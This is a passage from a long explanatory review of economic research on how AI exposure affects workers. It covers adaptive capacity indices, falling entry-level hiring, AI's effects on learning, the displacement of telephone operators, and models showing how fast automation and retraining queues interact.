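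His deeper doubt, in the earlier article on the limits of retraining, is whether there are enough good jobs. A course that gets one person into a well-paid job may only take it from someone else. If so, even a trial with excellent results is weak evidence of what would happen if everyone took the course. Katz and colleagues think this risk is smaller for sectoral programmes, because they aim at occupations where employers are short of staff, and people who lose out to a graduate there probably have other options. Their argument depends on the shortages lasting and on AI not displacing workers in those occupations.

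## Workers exposed to AI, 2022 to 2026

In the earlier cases, machines took over work such as typing, assembly and metal cutting, and raised the value of abstract work. Workers who moved up into abstract jobs avoided the harm, and men with high test scores moved up most often. Generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text and computer code on request, can also do part of the abstract work, such as drafting a report, checking a set of accounts or writing a program. The occupations most exposed to AI are mostly well paid, and most people in them have some education beyond high school.

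Many exposed workers benefited from earlier automation. They have more savings, and probably higher test scores, than the typists and factory workers it displaced, so they may find it easier to retrain. But the abstract jobs that displaced workers used to move into are now exposed too. AI might also help slower learners learn or do those jobs.

### Which exposed workers could cope with losing their jobs

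Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, scored 356 American occupations, covering about 96 percent of the workforce, on how well their workers could cope with losing their jobs. They call this adaptive capacity and build it from four measures:

- **Savings.** The median worker's savings, minus unsecured debts and not counting a home, car or business.
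- **Age.** The share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.
- **Local job density.** The number of workers per square mile in the places where the occupation's workers are, because crowded labour markets offer more openings.
- **Transferable skills.** How closely the occupation's skills and activities match those of other occupations, with more weight on large and growing ones.

The formula for transferable skills is

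*T*ᵢ = Σⱼ *E*ⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ)*S*ᵢⱼ ÷ Σⱼ *E*ⱼ(1 + *g*ⱼ)

where *S*ᵢⱼ is the similarity between occupation *i* and another occupation *j*, *E*ⱼ is the number of people who work in *j*, and *g*ⱼ is the growth that the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects for it up to 2034. Suppose there were only two other occupations. One has 3 million workers, will grow by 10 percent and has a similarity of 0.9. The other has 1 million workers, will shrink by 20 percent and has a similarity of 0.6. The score is then 0.84. Without the growth rates it would be 0.83, so the projections make little difference unless they are extreme.

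Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, average them with equal weights, and rank the occupations from 0 to 100. They compare the ranking with a widely used exposure score, which estimates the share of an occupation's tasks that a GPT-4-era language model could greatly speed up. GPT-4 came out in 2023, so the score doesn't reflect much of what newer models can do.

The quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI is 37.1 million people. Of these, 26.5 million work in occupations with above-median adaptive capacity, and 6.1 million work in occupations in the bottom quarter for that capacity. The table lists some occupations at each end.

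| Occupation | AI exposure | Adaptive capacity (0–100) | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59% | 14 | 1.7 million |
| General office clerks | 50% | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62% | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 58% | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64% | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50% | 99 | 341,000 |
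| Marketing managers | 60% | 100 | 385,000 |

The 6.1 million work in ten occupations, and the first three in the table account for more than four fifths of them. About 86 percent are women, according to Manning, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement*, a version of the study for the Brookings Institution. The total depends heavily on the cut-off. Based on Manning and Aguirre's figures, lowering it from the 25th percentile to the 20th would leave about 2.3 million people in the group, and raising it to just above the 30th would include about 7.4 million.

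### What the index leaves out

Exposed workers look well placed to adapt largely because they have savings. The correlation between exposure and adaptive capacity is 0.50, but it would be about 0.3 without savings, judging by the correlations that Manning and Aguirre publish for the separate measures. Savings help people get through a spell without work and could pay for a course, but Manning and Aguirre report that the evidence on whether savings lead to a better-paid new job is weak. One study they cite found that graduates lost about 20 percent of their wages after displacement, compared with 3 percent for people who had not finished high school, though Athey and colleagues found smaller losses among the better educated in Sweden.

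The index also doesn't measure cognitive ability. Its skills measure compares what two jobs require but doesn't account for how fast a person could learn the skills they lack. The index gives each occupation a single score, although people in the same occupation can have very different prospects. For example, American men in routine jobs moved up far more often if they had high test scores. Some of the 2.5 million office clerks would probably retrain easily, while some financial analysts probably would not.

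Manning and colleagues add that the index works best when one occupation shrinks while related ones stay stable. This is a serious limitation for clerks, because the jobs most like a secretary's include receptionist and office clerk, which are also exposed to AI. If employers cut all three together, a secretary would have the skills for the other two jobs but find no vacancies.

In *Discussion of "AI Exposure and the Adaptive Capacity of Workers"* (2025), which responds to an earlier draft of that paper, the economist Dimitris Papanikolaou mainly argues that exposure is not the same as displacement. If a technology can do a little of everything in an occupation, demand for its workers usually falls. If it does one task very well, workers can spend more time on the others, and demand may rise. For example, software that handles expense reports makes an economist more productive, whereas automatic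 switching left telephone operators with nothing to do.

He also warns that workers can lose even when demand for their occupation grows. In American data from 1980 to 2010, he and his colleagues found that technologies that raised demand for an occupation raised the earnings of new entrants but slightly lowered those of incumbents. Older workers and those who earned more than their peers lost the most, probably because they had invested the most in the old way of working. German machinists who had never learned to program lost out similarly. An index that ranks occupations can't show this, because the workers who gain and those who lose have the same job title.

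### How many people may have to move

In *Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million American workers, or 7 percent of employees, may have to switch occupations. The estimate ranges from 6 to 16 million, depending on how fast firms automate. In their base case, automation reduces the demand for labour by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs over the next decade, while economic growth adds more than 40 million. Much of this change happens within occupations.

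Only about one in seven of these workers could move into a growing occupation with little or no retraining. Almost half would face large skill gaps, lower pay or requirements for extra credentials. More than 70 percent of the shrinking employment is in the lowest-paid two fifths of jobs, and about 60 percent of the growing employment is in the highest-paid two fifths, so many workers would have to move into better-paid jobs. Roughly 85 percent of the growing jobs require a credential, such as a degree, certificate or licence.

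Some of these credentials are required by law, while others are employers' preferences, which employers could drop. Market advocates who blame licences for keeping people out of work would welcome fewer requirements, but some credentials, such as those in nursing, exist because mistakes are dangerous. The model includes how long a legally required credential takes to earn, but not how many displaced workers would pass.

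Ramírez and colleagues say these figures are model outputs, not measurements. McKinsey also sells companies advice on this kind of change, so it has an interest in the change looking large.

Economic models that include retraining can produce less alarming results. In *Labor, Despite AI*, Chequer, Herkenhoff and colleagues simulate twenty years of improving AI, with far lower adoption costs and a ninefold rise in exposure. Long-run unemployment stays below 6.5 percent, which they attribute partly to workers retraining. The simulation puts the market argument in mathematical form, but it assumes that workers can and do retrain, so it isn't evidence that they will.

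### What has happened to employment so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month at firms that used ADP throughout the period. From November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, to June 2026, total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent. It grew by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of mass job losses.

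Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15 percent a year earlier. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

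Firms mostly caused the gap by hiring fewer young people rather than dismissing them. Base pay has not adjusted in the same way. So far the market signal has appeared in entry-level vacancies, which workers already in exposed jobs may not notice.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the whole gap. It shrinks when they control for the education an occupation requires, some of the differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the explanation that higher rates caused it. The falls in employment are also concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them work.

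Other research finds a similar split by age. Atkinson and Yamco's *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure* (Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, 2026) found that AI exposure was associated with employment declines only among younger workers. In Germany, the ifo Institute's *AI and the Labor Market* (2026) reports that employment fell among career starters in highly exposed occupations but was stable overall. In France, *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations. Terminations also fell, and total employment did not differ clearly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

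Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in unemployment among American graduates aged 22 to 25 in the summer of 2026, compared with earlier summers, older graduates or young people without degrees. They studied June, July and August because graduates look for their first jobs in those months. Counting graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one made the rate nearly two percentage points higher, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

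These results can all be true. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in sales or at a hospital, which lowers employment in exposed occupations without raising unemployment. If this is what happened, markets have been moving people away from exposed work, but mainly people who had not yet started in it. Choosing a first occupation is much easier than changing occupations at 45. In France, where terminations fell, existing workers seem if anything to have stayed in their jobs, so there are few AI-displaced workers whose retraining could be studied. The closest evidence is the rise in earnings among public trainees from exposed jobs, but most of them had probably not lost their jobs to AI.

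Workers may be finding it easier to recognize that their jobs are at risk, an early step towards retraining. In 2022 most German workers underestimated how much of their work machines could do. Marginal Revolution's *More optimistic results on AI and job markets* (2026) quotes the economist Jon Hartley, whose research with three colleagues found that workers see a substantial risk of displacement, especially when they have used AI and seen that it can do key parts of their job. A clerk can test in an afternoon whether a chatbot writes a good letter, while a machinist in 1990 could not try out a computer-controlled machine at home.

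### Who moved to less exposed work

In *Navigating the skill diversity frontier*, Carpanelli, Duszynski and Stephany (2026) used a sample of 2.4 million American LinkedIn profiles to study which workers moved to safer jobs. They measured how specialised and how diverse the skills were that each person listed between 2020 and 2022, then followed each person from 2023 to 2025. Specialised skills are narrow ones that build on others, as generative AI builds on statistics, while diverse skills are spread over many fields, such as finance, marketing and health care.

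Workers with more diverse skills were more likely to move sideways into an occupation with lower AI exposure, and they added more new skills to their profiles. Specialisation made no clear difference to these moves, but specialists worked in better-paid occupations. Ek found a similar pattern in Sweden, where generalists left declining routine jobs more easily and specialists had more pay to lose.

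A worker whose diversity was one standard deviation higher was only about 0.1 percentage points more likely to move to a less exposed occupation. With a sample of 1.6 million people, even tiny differences are statistically significant. Carpanelli and colleagues also conclude that people who combine depth with breadth are the most ready to adopt AI skills, but the relationship was slightly negative after they controlled for other characteristics.

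LinkedIn members choose which skills to list, and they are more highly skilled than the workforce as a whole. The data include no ability test either. People who learn quickly will tend to collect skills in several fields and to change jobs successfully, so broad skills might be a sign of learning ability rather than the cause of the job change.

### Whether AI narrows the gap between workers

If AI can do the part of a job that a worker finds hardest, the worker may need less ability to do the job. Althoff and Reichardt's forecast that AI will reduce wage inequality depends on this effect, and experiments can test it directly.

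Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 Argentines aged 25 to 45. About half had completed less than half of a degree beyond high school, and the rest had more education. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a café, a food delivery service or an appliance store, and had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1.

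The better-educated group scored 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less educated group without AI, and 0.14 higher with it. With AI, scores rose by 1.24 standard deviations among the less educated and 0.83 among the better educated, so less educated people with AI did far better than better-educated people without it. Chat records show that the better educated used the assistant somewhat more effectively, for example by giving it more detail, which may explain why a small gap remained.

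Studies of workers in the same occupation often find that AI helps the weaker ones more. Cruces and colleagues cite a trial with 5,172 customer-support agents, in which an AI assistant raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average and by 30 to 34 percent among novices and weaker agents. In another trial, consultants in the weaker half improved by 43 percent and those in the stronger half by 17 percent. But they also cite cases where the stronger workers benefited more. Among 160,000 software developers, only the experienced became more productive. Kenyan entrepreneurs who received AI business advice did better if their businesses were already doing well and worse if they were not.

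The Kenyan case may differ because an entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business, and a bad decision costs money, whereas a support agent can read out a suggested answer. Displaced workers will probably benefit most from AI in jobs with well-defined tasks, but those jobs are also the easiest to automate completely.

### Performing better without learning

A worker who does a task well only with AI has not gained the skill. This matters for retraining because exams for licences and certificates usually test what people can do unaided, and most of the growing jobs in McKinsey's forecast require a credential.

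Cruces and colleagues took the AI assistant away and asked everyone to explain the cause of the problem and answer two factual questions. Less educated people who had used AI did slightly better than less educated people who had not, by 0.17 standard deviations, so they had not simply handed over the work. But they scored 0.20 standard deviations below better-educated people who had used AI. Those who used the assistant heavily and also worked hard themselves did much better than the rest. The questions came straight after the task and covered the same material, so they are a weak test of lasting skill.

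Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews experiments designed to measure learning. The table shows some of them.

| Who used AI, and how | Performance with AI | Later performance without AI, compared with people who had no AI |
|---|---|---|
| High school students practising mathematics with an ordinary chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| The same, with a chatbot set up to give hints | 127% better | No clear difference |
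| Software engineers learning a new programming library | No clear time saving | 17% worse on a quiz |
| 120 people studying with an unrestricted chatbot | Not given | 11 percentage points worse after 45 days |
| 211 people in a supervised experiment | Not given | 0.27 standard deviations better, mostly lasting a week |

One explanation, which Fan calls strong but not yet established, is that the result depends on whether people do the thinking themselves. In the last experiment, people who asked the assistant to explain ideas gained most, and those who had it write text lost their gains once they could no longer use it. In another trial with 968 people, participants practised conversations that called for empathy, got AI feedback on their attempts, and improved by almost a full standard deviation. However, participants in most of these experiments chose how to use the tool, so stronger learners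 may have asked for explanations more often. The comparison between the two chatbots for mathematics students avoids this problem because the experimenters assigned each student a chatbot.

The engineers' quiz covered concepts, reading code and finding errors, according to *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026). People need these skills to check what an AI has written, so learning with AI may have left the engineers less able to supervise it.

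Two other experiments suggest that the harm can appear quickly. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 354 people, some of whom had an AI assistant, worked through 15 fraction problems. The experimenters then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse on these and gave up more readily. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 items a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Part of that gap may exist because weaker solvers were more likely to ask.

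In the learning model, an assistant that explains and gives hints raises *a*, the skill gained from each hour of study. An assistant that supplies answers reduces *s*, the time a person spends learning, even though the hours at the desk stay the same. A course could be designed so that the assistant gives explanations and hints, but someone who retrains alone with a general chatbot, the case often assumed in the market argument, has to resist using it for answers.

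Some evidence suggests that AI can weaken the link between ability and learning. In Anand and Idan (2026), *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, participants taught themselves a technical subject with either AI or traditional materials. Those with AI did better on average, and neither their grades nor their prior knowledge predicted who gained most. The gains went to people who were good at questioning the model and checking its answers, while some of the others gained nothing or did worse. Giving people conceptual maps of the subject made their results more equal. The participants stood in for graduates early in their careers, so their grades probably covered a narrow range, and skill at checking answers may itself depend on cognitive ability. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about people at the 13th percentile of ability.

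### If the abstract jobs disappear too

The opposing worry is that AI will do the abstract jobs itself. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) reports an experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks. On average, unaided people scored 3.52 out of 7, while the best AI models working alone scored above 6. The tasks were self-contained and needed no action in the outside world, so they suited AI better than most real jobs do.

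The gap between weak and strong workers can narrow because neither contributes much. If an AI can score 6 by itself, a weak worker and a strong worker who both pass on its answer will score about the same. An employer then has little reason to pay either of them well, or to hire both. AI that lets a former clerk do an analyst's work could therefore lower the analyst's pay by the time the clerk moves into the job.

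Employers have not yet removed the jobs exposed to AI. Papanikolaou reports that relative demand for the highest-paid occupations, which were the most exposed, rose modestly at firms that adopted AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of experienced workers grew faster in occupations that depend on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on codified knowledge, the kind found in textbooks and written procedures.

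Displaced workers who retrain are beginners in their new occupation, whatever their age. A course mostly teaches codified knowledge, and a 45-year-old secretary who completes one in bookkeeping or programming will apply for the entry-level jobs that employers are filling less often. Employers may value the secretary's experience of offices and customers, but they can also choose from young graduates, whom they are hiring in smaller numbers and who have more working years ahead of them.

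Fewer junior jobs would also mean fewer places to learn. Fan cites economists who argue that automating entry-level tasks removes the work through which juniors acquire tacit skill, much as the loss of clerical jobs removed a route to better jobs for earlier generations. If so, AI could make abstract work easier to do but harder to master. Displaced workers would then have a better chance in health care or construction, where McKinsey expects much of the job growth. An AI tutor could help with the theory those jobs require, but practical training would still need instructors, employers and time.

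## How fast a workforce can adjust

Displaced workers who retrain for nursing or construction need instructors and an employer willing to take on beginners. Both are in limited supply, so how fast workers can retrain depends partly on how many need them at once.

A workforce can move out of shrinking jobs if current workers retrain, or if they stay until they retire while young people choose other work. German metalworking relied heavily on young people to adjust after the 1987 apprenticeship reform.

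When only young workers adjust, how quickly an occupation shrinks depends on how fast older workers retire. If one worker in 36 retires each year, an occupation that stops hiring loses 13 percent of its workers in five years, a third in 15 and half in 25. Occupations with high turnover shrink faster, since people also leave for other jobs. But an employer who wants to automate most of a job within five years will usually have to dismiss people or find them other work.

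### Telephone operators and the women who came after them

In the early twentieth century, operators connected American telephone calls by plugging wires into a switchboard. Nearly all were white women born in the United States, and most were young. In 1920 about 4 percent of young working women from this background were operators. AT&T, which ran most of the network, then began to install mechanical switches that let callers dial for themselves. Preparing an exchange took two or three years, but the changeover took a few minutes.

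In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used differences in when cities switched to dialling. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, and Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, in 1939. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched before the 1940 census with about 2,600 that did not. City size was the best single predictor of when a city switched, but it left much of the timing unexplained. Before the switch, young women's employment had followed similar trends in both groups of cities.

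After a city automated its telephone exchange, the number of young women working as operators fell by 50 to 80 percent. Women who reached working age afterwards were still as likely to have a job as before, and no more likely to be married or in school. More of them became typists and secretaries, which paid about the same, or worked in restaurants, which paid less. The youngest, aged 16 to 20, went mostly into restaurant work.

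The finding about employment is less certain than it sounds. If every lost operator job had left one young woman out of work, the employment rate would have fallen by only about 0.7 percentage points, and the estimates barely rule out a fall of that size. The changes in occupation are better evidence. The share of working women employed in restaurants rose by about 0.8 points. If the operator jobs had simply vanished, it would have risen by only 0.06 points, because fewer women would have been working.

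Feigenbaum and Gross think employers found new uses for women who would otherwise have become operators. Most of the growth in typing and secretarial work came in industries that had not previously employed such workers in the same city. A doctor, for example, might have hired a stenographer to take patient notes. Pay in these jobs did not fall detectably, although the data are too imprecise to rule out a change of 10 percent either way. This is close to what the market argument predicts, but the adjustment seems to have needed a healthy economy. In the cities the Great Depression hit hardest, young women's employment did fall after the switch to automation.

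The women already working at the switchboards did worse. Many married and changed their surnames between censuses, so the economists used family trees from the genealogy site FamilySearch to trace about 27,000 operators. They compared these operators with working women of the same age and background in the same neighbourhoods. By the next census, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than they would otherwise have been, and 4 points less likely to be working at all. Those who had been over 25 were 7 points less likely to be working. Those who still worked were about 10 points more likely to have dropped to a lower-paying occupation. These averages understate the harm to women who wanted a career, because most operators would have left paid work within ten years anyway, often after marrying.

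Ability is a poor explanation for the difference between the two groups. Telephone companies generally wanted high school graduates who could calculate quickly, and some gave applicants aptitude tests. The operators who lost their jobs had been selected in much the same way as the women who would have been hired after them. Feigenbaum and Gross point to the years that older operators had spent on skills that suddenly had no use.

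Each city switched to dial telephones overnight, but the whole country took decades. Only 60 percent of AT&T's telephones had dials by 1940, and the last exchanges switched in 1978. The machines also replaced workers in only one occupation, at a time when office work was growing quickly. If automation reached many occupations in every city within a few years, young people would have fewer other jobs to choose from.

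### Why adjustment through the young takes decades

After computers raised pay in some occupations, employment there took a generation to respond. Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar (2024), in *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions*, studied American men in occupations that made heavy use of information technology. Pay in these occupations rose relative to others during the 1980s, but employment in them did not grow relative to others until after 2000. Men under 30 accounted for nearly all of the growth.

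After 1900, by contrast, electricity and assembly lines raised demand for factory workers such as machinists and toolmakers. Employment in these occupations grew within two decades with little rise in relative pay, and older men moved into them almost as readily as younger men.

Adão and colleagues attribute the contrast to how much the growing jobs differed from other work. Factory jobs in 1900 involved much the same mix of manual, routine and thinking tasks as other jobs at the time, while the jobs that gained most from computers, such as scientist and manager, involved a different mix from other jobs. In their model, existing workers can move as soon as relative pay changes, but only if their skills transfer. If few can move, employers bid up pay in the growing jobs, which gives young people a stronger reason to train for them, though young people still enter the workforce one cohort at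 a time.

Adão and colleagues measured the delay as the share of the eventual change in employment that a worker alive at the start could expect to miss. This share was about half for the computer era and close to zero for the early factories.

These figures come from a model in which older workers could not switch at all in the computer era and could switch freely in the factory era. The economists chose those extremes because they fit the data. Differences in incumbents' mobility could explain both histories, but the model can't show why older men stayed put. Some may have lacked a degree or the money for a course, while others may have struggled to learn the work or seen no reason to leave. The data include no measure of ability. An earlier version, *Technological Transitions with Skill Heterogeneity Across Generations*, found that recent technologies also had a strong effect on training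 among the young and a weak effect among older workers.

If this explanation is right, the speed of adjustment to AI will depend on how closely the growing jobs resemble the shrinking ones. McKinsey estimates that only about one in seven workers who may have to switch occupations could do so with little or no retraining, which suggests that the resemblance is weak.

### A queue for retraining

Employers could automate much faster than one generation of workers replaces another, and most of the adjustment would then fall on people already in the workforce. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models what happens when these workers all need help at the same time, keeping the total amount of automation fixed and changing only its speed.

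He starts with how adoption spreads. Let *a* be the share of the eventual automation that employers have already carried out. It changes each year by

*κ* × *a* × (1 − *a*)

where *κ* sets the speed. Adoption is slow at first, fastest when half of the change is complete, and slow again at the end. With *κ* at 0.3, adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10 to 90 percent. With *κ* at 1, it takes 4.4 years.

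Levy Yeyati assumes that machines eventually take over 35 percent of the work people do, and that employers have already made a tenth of this change. The remaining change displaces 31.5 percent of the workforce whether it happens slowly or quickly. But at the peak, the slower path displaces 2.6 percent of the workforce a year and the faster one 8.75 percent.

Displaced workers then join a queue. The number who complete retraining each year is

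*M* = *Z* × (1 − e^(−*ρU*/*Z*))

Here *U* is the number of people in the queue, including those already training, and *Z* is the most people the system can get into new work in a year. The rate *ρ* is how fast people finish when there is no crowding. He sets it at 1.26 a year, so about 72 percent finish within twelve months. Retraining here covers every successful route into a new job, including learning at work. In the main scenario *Z* is 2.6 percent of the workforce a year, equal to peak displacement on the slower path.

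The table applies the formula to a workforce of 100 million, in which at most 2.6 million people a year can complete retraining.

| People in the queue | Completions per year | Average time to finish, if the queue stays this long and nobody gives up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1.0 million | 1.0 year |
| 5 million | 2.4 million | 2.1 years |
| 10 million | 2.6 million | 3.8 years |

When the retraining queue is ten times as long, only 2.6 times as many workers complete retraining. On the faster path, 28 percent of the workforce lose their jobs in 4.4 years, but the system can handle at most 11.5 percent of the workforce in that time. So when adoption reaches 90 percent, about one worker in six is still in the queue or has given up.

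People in the queue can leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability benefits or retiring. Chances to do this come up at random, and a worker takes one if it is worth more than staying. A longer queue makes staying less attractive because a new job is further off. A wave of retrained workers also lowers pay in the jobs they enter, which makes the new job worth less. The change in the queue each year is therefore

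newly displaced workers − completions − people who leave the labour force

On the slower path, 8 percent of displaced workers leave for good, compared with 26 percent on the faster path. Those who leave make up about 2.5 percent of the whole workforce on the slower path and 8.2 percent on the faster one.

Faster adoption also brings its benefits sooner, so Levy Yeyati calculated how large the benefits must be to offset the losses. If only paid work counts, the remaining automation must raise output per worker by at least 12.0 percent. About 8.1 points of that offset the lost work of people who leave, and 3.8 points offset the time people spend in the queue. His welfare measure also counts the free time of people who leave, which he values at 58 percent of their lost earnings, and this lowers the break-even gain to 7.2 percent. Neither measure gives extra weight to displaced workers, so a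 transition can break even while they lose heavily.

Each person who joins the queue also slows everyone else in it. A worker displaced at the peak of the slower path loses the equivalent of 1.22 years of average earnings and costs other people in the queue another 1.29 years. A worker displaced five years later costs others only 0.46 years. Employers don't pay these costs, so automating at the peak can be profitable for a firm even when waiting would be better overall.

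### What the results depend on

Levy Yeyati chose the model's values for leaving the labour force so that the slower path would match the 8 percent in a January 2024 survey of displaced American workers. Only the 26 percent figure is a prediction. The survey interviewed people once, so it can't show whether those outside the labour force stayed out. It found 4 percent of people under 35 outside the labour force and 18 percent of those aged 55 to 67, but the model applies the same rule for leaving to all workers. A faster transition would probably push out mainly older people, as reorganisation did in Germany.

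Nobody has measured how many people a year a country can retrain, and the results depend heavily on this number. The table shows the break-even gains for the same acceleration, from 14.6 to 4.4 years, at different retraining capacities.

| Most people who can complete retraining each year, as a share of the workforce | Break-even gain, welfare | Break-even gain, market output |
|---|---|---|
| 5.25% | 3.4% | 5.5% |
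| 2.63% (main scenario) | 7.2% | 12.0% |
| 1.31% | 9.0% | 15.5% |
| 0.44% | 7.6% | 13.6% |

The thresholds fall again at the bottom of the table because so many people already leave under the slower path that speeding up does less additional harm. With half the capacity of the main scenario, 24 percent leave under the slower path and 45 percent under the faster one.

The other important assumption is the share of work that machines eventually take over. The break-even gain for welfare is 7.2 percent at the baseline share of 35 percent, 3.8 percent at a share of 25 percent, and 9.9 percent at 45 percent. Changing the assumed value of free time moves the break-even gain between 6.1 and 9.5 percent. Changing the shape of the retraining formula makes little difference.

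The model also has nobody retiring from a threatened job before a machine reaches it, and no school leavers avoiding such jobs. If one worker in 36 retires each year, retirement would remove a third of the people in these jobs over 14.6 years but only 11 percent over 4.4 years. Including retirement would shorten the queue on both paths, probably more on the slower one, so the harm from speeding up automation could be larger than the model suggests.

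### When people learn at different speeds

In Levy Yeyati's model, all workers complete retraining at the same rate when there is no crowding. He set that rate by averaging the rates in American public training records, which were 1.37 a year for young workers, 1.27 for the middle group and 1.07 for the oldest. Caseworkers had approved these people for training, so the rate may be too high for displaced workers in general. The average also leaves out any differences in learning speed.

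Differences in how fast people retrain can slow a workforce's adjustment even when the average rate stays the same, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that everyone completes retraining at a rate of 0.3 a year. The share who have finished after *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.3*t*), which is 78 percent after five years. If half instead complete it at 0.5 a year and half at 0.1, the average rate is still 0.3, but only 66 percent have finished after five years.

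| Years since the start | Finished, everyone at 0.3 | Finished, half at 0.5 and half at 0.1 | Slow learners among those still unfinished in the mixed group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 24% | 60% |
| 5 | 78% | 66% | 88% |
| 10 | 95% | 81% | 98% |

Quick learners finish first, so the people still in training are increasingly slow learners and the pace drops. The mixed group needs more than eight years to reach 78 percent. The two groups look almost the same after one year, so a government that judged a programme by its first year would expect the remaining trainees to finish much sooner than they will.

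The gap depends on how much people differ in learning speed. A fivefold difference is probably too high an estimate for most courses. In the US Navy's airframe experiment, most of the low-scoring men repeated most stages, which suggests that they needed roughly twice the usual time. If half of workers complete retraining at a rate of 0.4 a year and half at 0.2, 75 percent have finished after five years, only three points fewer than if everyone retrained at the average rate. Differences in learning speed seriously delay adjustment only if they are large, or if slow learners also have less money, less schooling or worse access to courses.

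Limited places make the delay worse. Suppose a college has 100 places and everyone stays until they finish. If everyone has a completion rate of 0.3 a year, the average stay is three years and four months, and 30 people finish each year. If the college admits equal numbers of people with rates of 0.5 and 0.1, the average stay is six years and only 17 finish each year. With rates of 0.4 and 0.2, about 27 finish. The college could produce more graduates by admitting quick learners first, and American sectoral programmes already screen for reading and mathematics. Slow learners would then wait longest, and in Levy Yeyati's model longer waits lead people to give up.

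### Workers who cannot borrow

Few displaced workers can borrow enough to live on until their earnings recover, which is another reason to think that firms automate too quickly. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) models an economy in which displaced workers take a long time to move and can borrow only a little.

In a hypothetical example, a firm that can borrow at 5 percent values 105 dollars next year the same as 100 dollars today. A displaced clerk who has no savings and is behind on the rent might give up 120 dollars next year to have 100 today. If the firm delays part of its automation for a year, the clerk keeps some income when she needs it most. This can be worth more to her than the delay costs the firm, but the firm has no reason to consider her situation.

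Beraja and Zorzi found that the best speed of automation was considerably lower than the market speed, and that slowing down raised welfare by 4 percent. In their model, the government taxes automation for the sake of efficiency, even if it does not care about inequality. The gains remained important even with generous social insurance. Like Levy Yeyati's thresholds, the 4 percent figure comes from a simulation, and it depends on how hard it is for workers to borrow and move.

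The two arguments reinforce each other. Levy Yeyati does not limit borrowing, so the workers in his model never run out of money while they wait, as real workers can. The occupations that combine high AI exposure with low adaptive capacity are mostly secretaries and office clerks, whose adaptive capacity is low partly because they have little saved.

### Crowding in the old jobs and the new ones

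Retraining more people could also encourage employers to automate. *The push to reskill workers displaced by AI could backfire*, from UNC Kenan-Flagler, describes research by Seyed Morteza Emadi on this effect. When workers leave an occupation to retrain, those who remain become scarcer and more expensive, which gives employers more reason to automate the work.

He expects this only when three conditions hold at once. Displaced workers must all need the same kind of training, the technology must be good enough that a small rise in wages speeds up its adoption, and there must already be too few people left doing the work by hand. Otherwise, he expects more training places to help as intended. AT&T's experience offers little support for the idea, because Feigenbaum and Gross found that city size and the growing complexity of the network drove automation, while local labour market conditions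 mattered little.

Emadi's argument concerns the jobs people leave, while Levy Yeyati's model includes crowding in the jobs they enter, where each new arrival lowers pay for everyone. By his formula, pay in those jobs ends up about 22 percent lower on the slower path and 18 percent lower on the faster one, because fewer people complete the move on the faster path. Pay falls earlier on the faster path because more people arrive at once.

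These falls are large partly because Levy Yeyati leaves out an effect that the market argument relies on, which is that savings from automation increase demand for retrained workers. His model counts the savings only towards total output. When mechanical switches replaced telephone operators, demand for typists and waitresses grew, and young women did not push other workers out of those jobs. But the operators' share of employment was tiny compared with a third of the workforce. His main result does not depend on the fall in pay, since the break-even gain for welfare rises slightly, to between 7.7 and 8.0 percent, when the new jobs can absorb more people with a smaller drop in pay.

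### The case for adopting quickly

Slower adoption also makes everyone wait longer for cheaper and better goods and services. In Levy Yeyati's scenario, cutting the main phase from 14.6 to 4.4 years brings the full gain forward by about six years on average. If that gain is 10 percent of annual output, having it six years sooner is worth roughly 60 percent of one year's output, before discounting.

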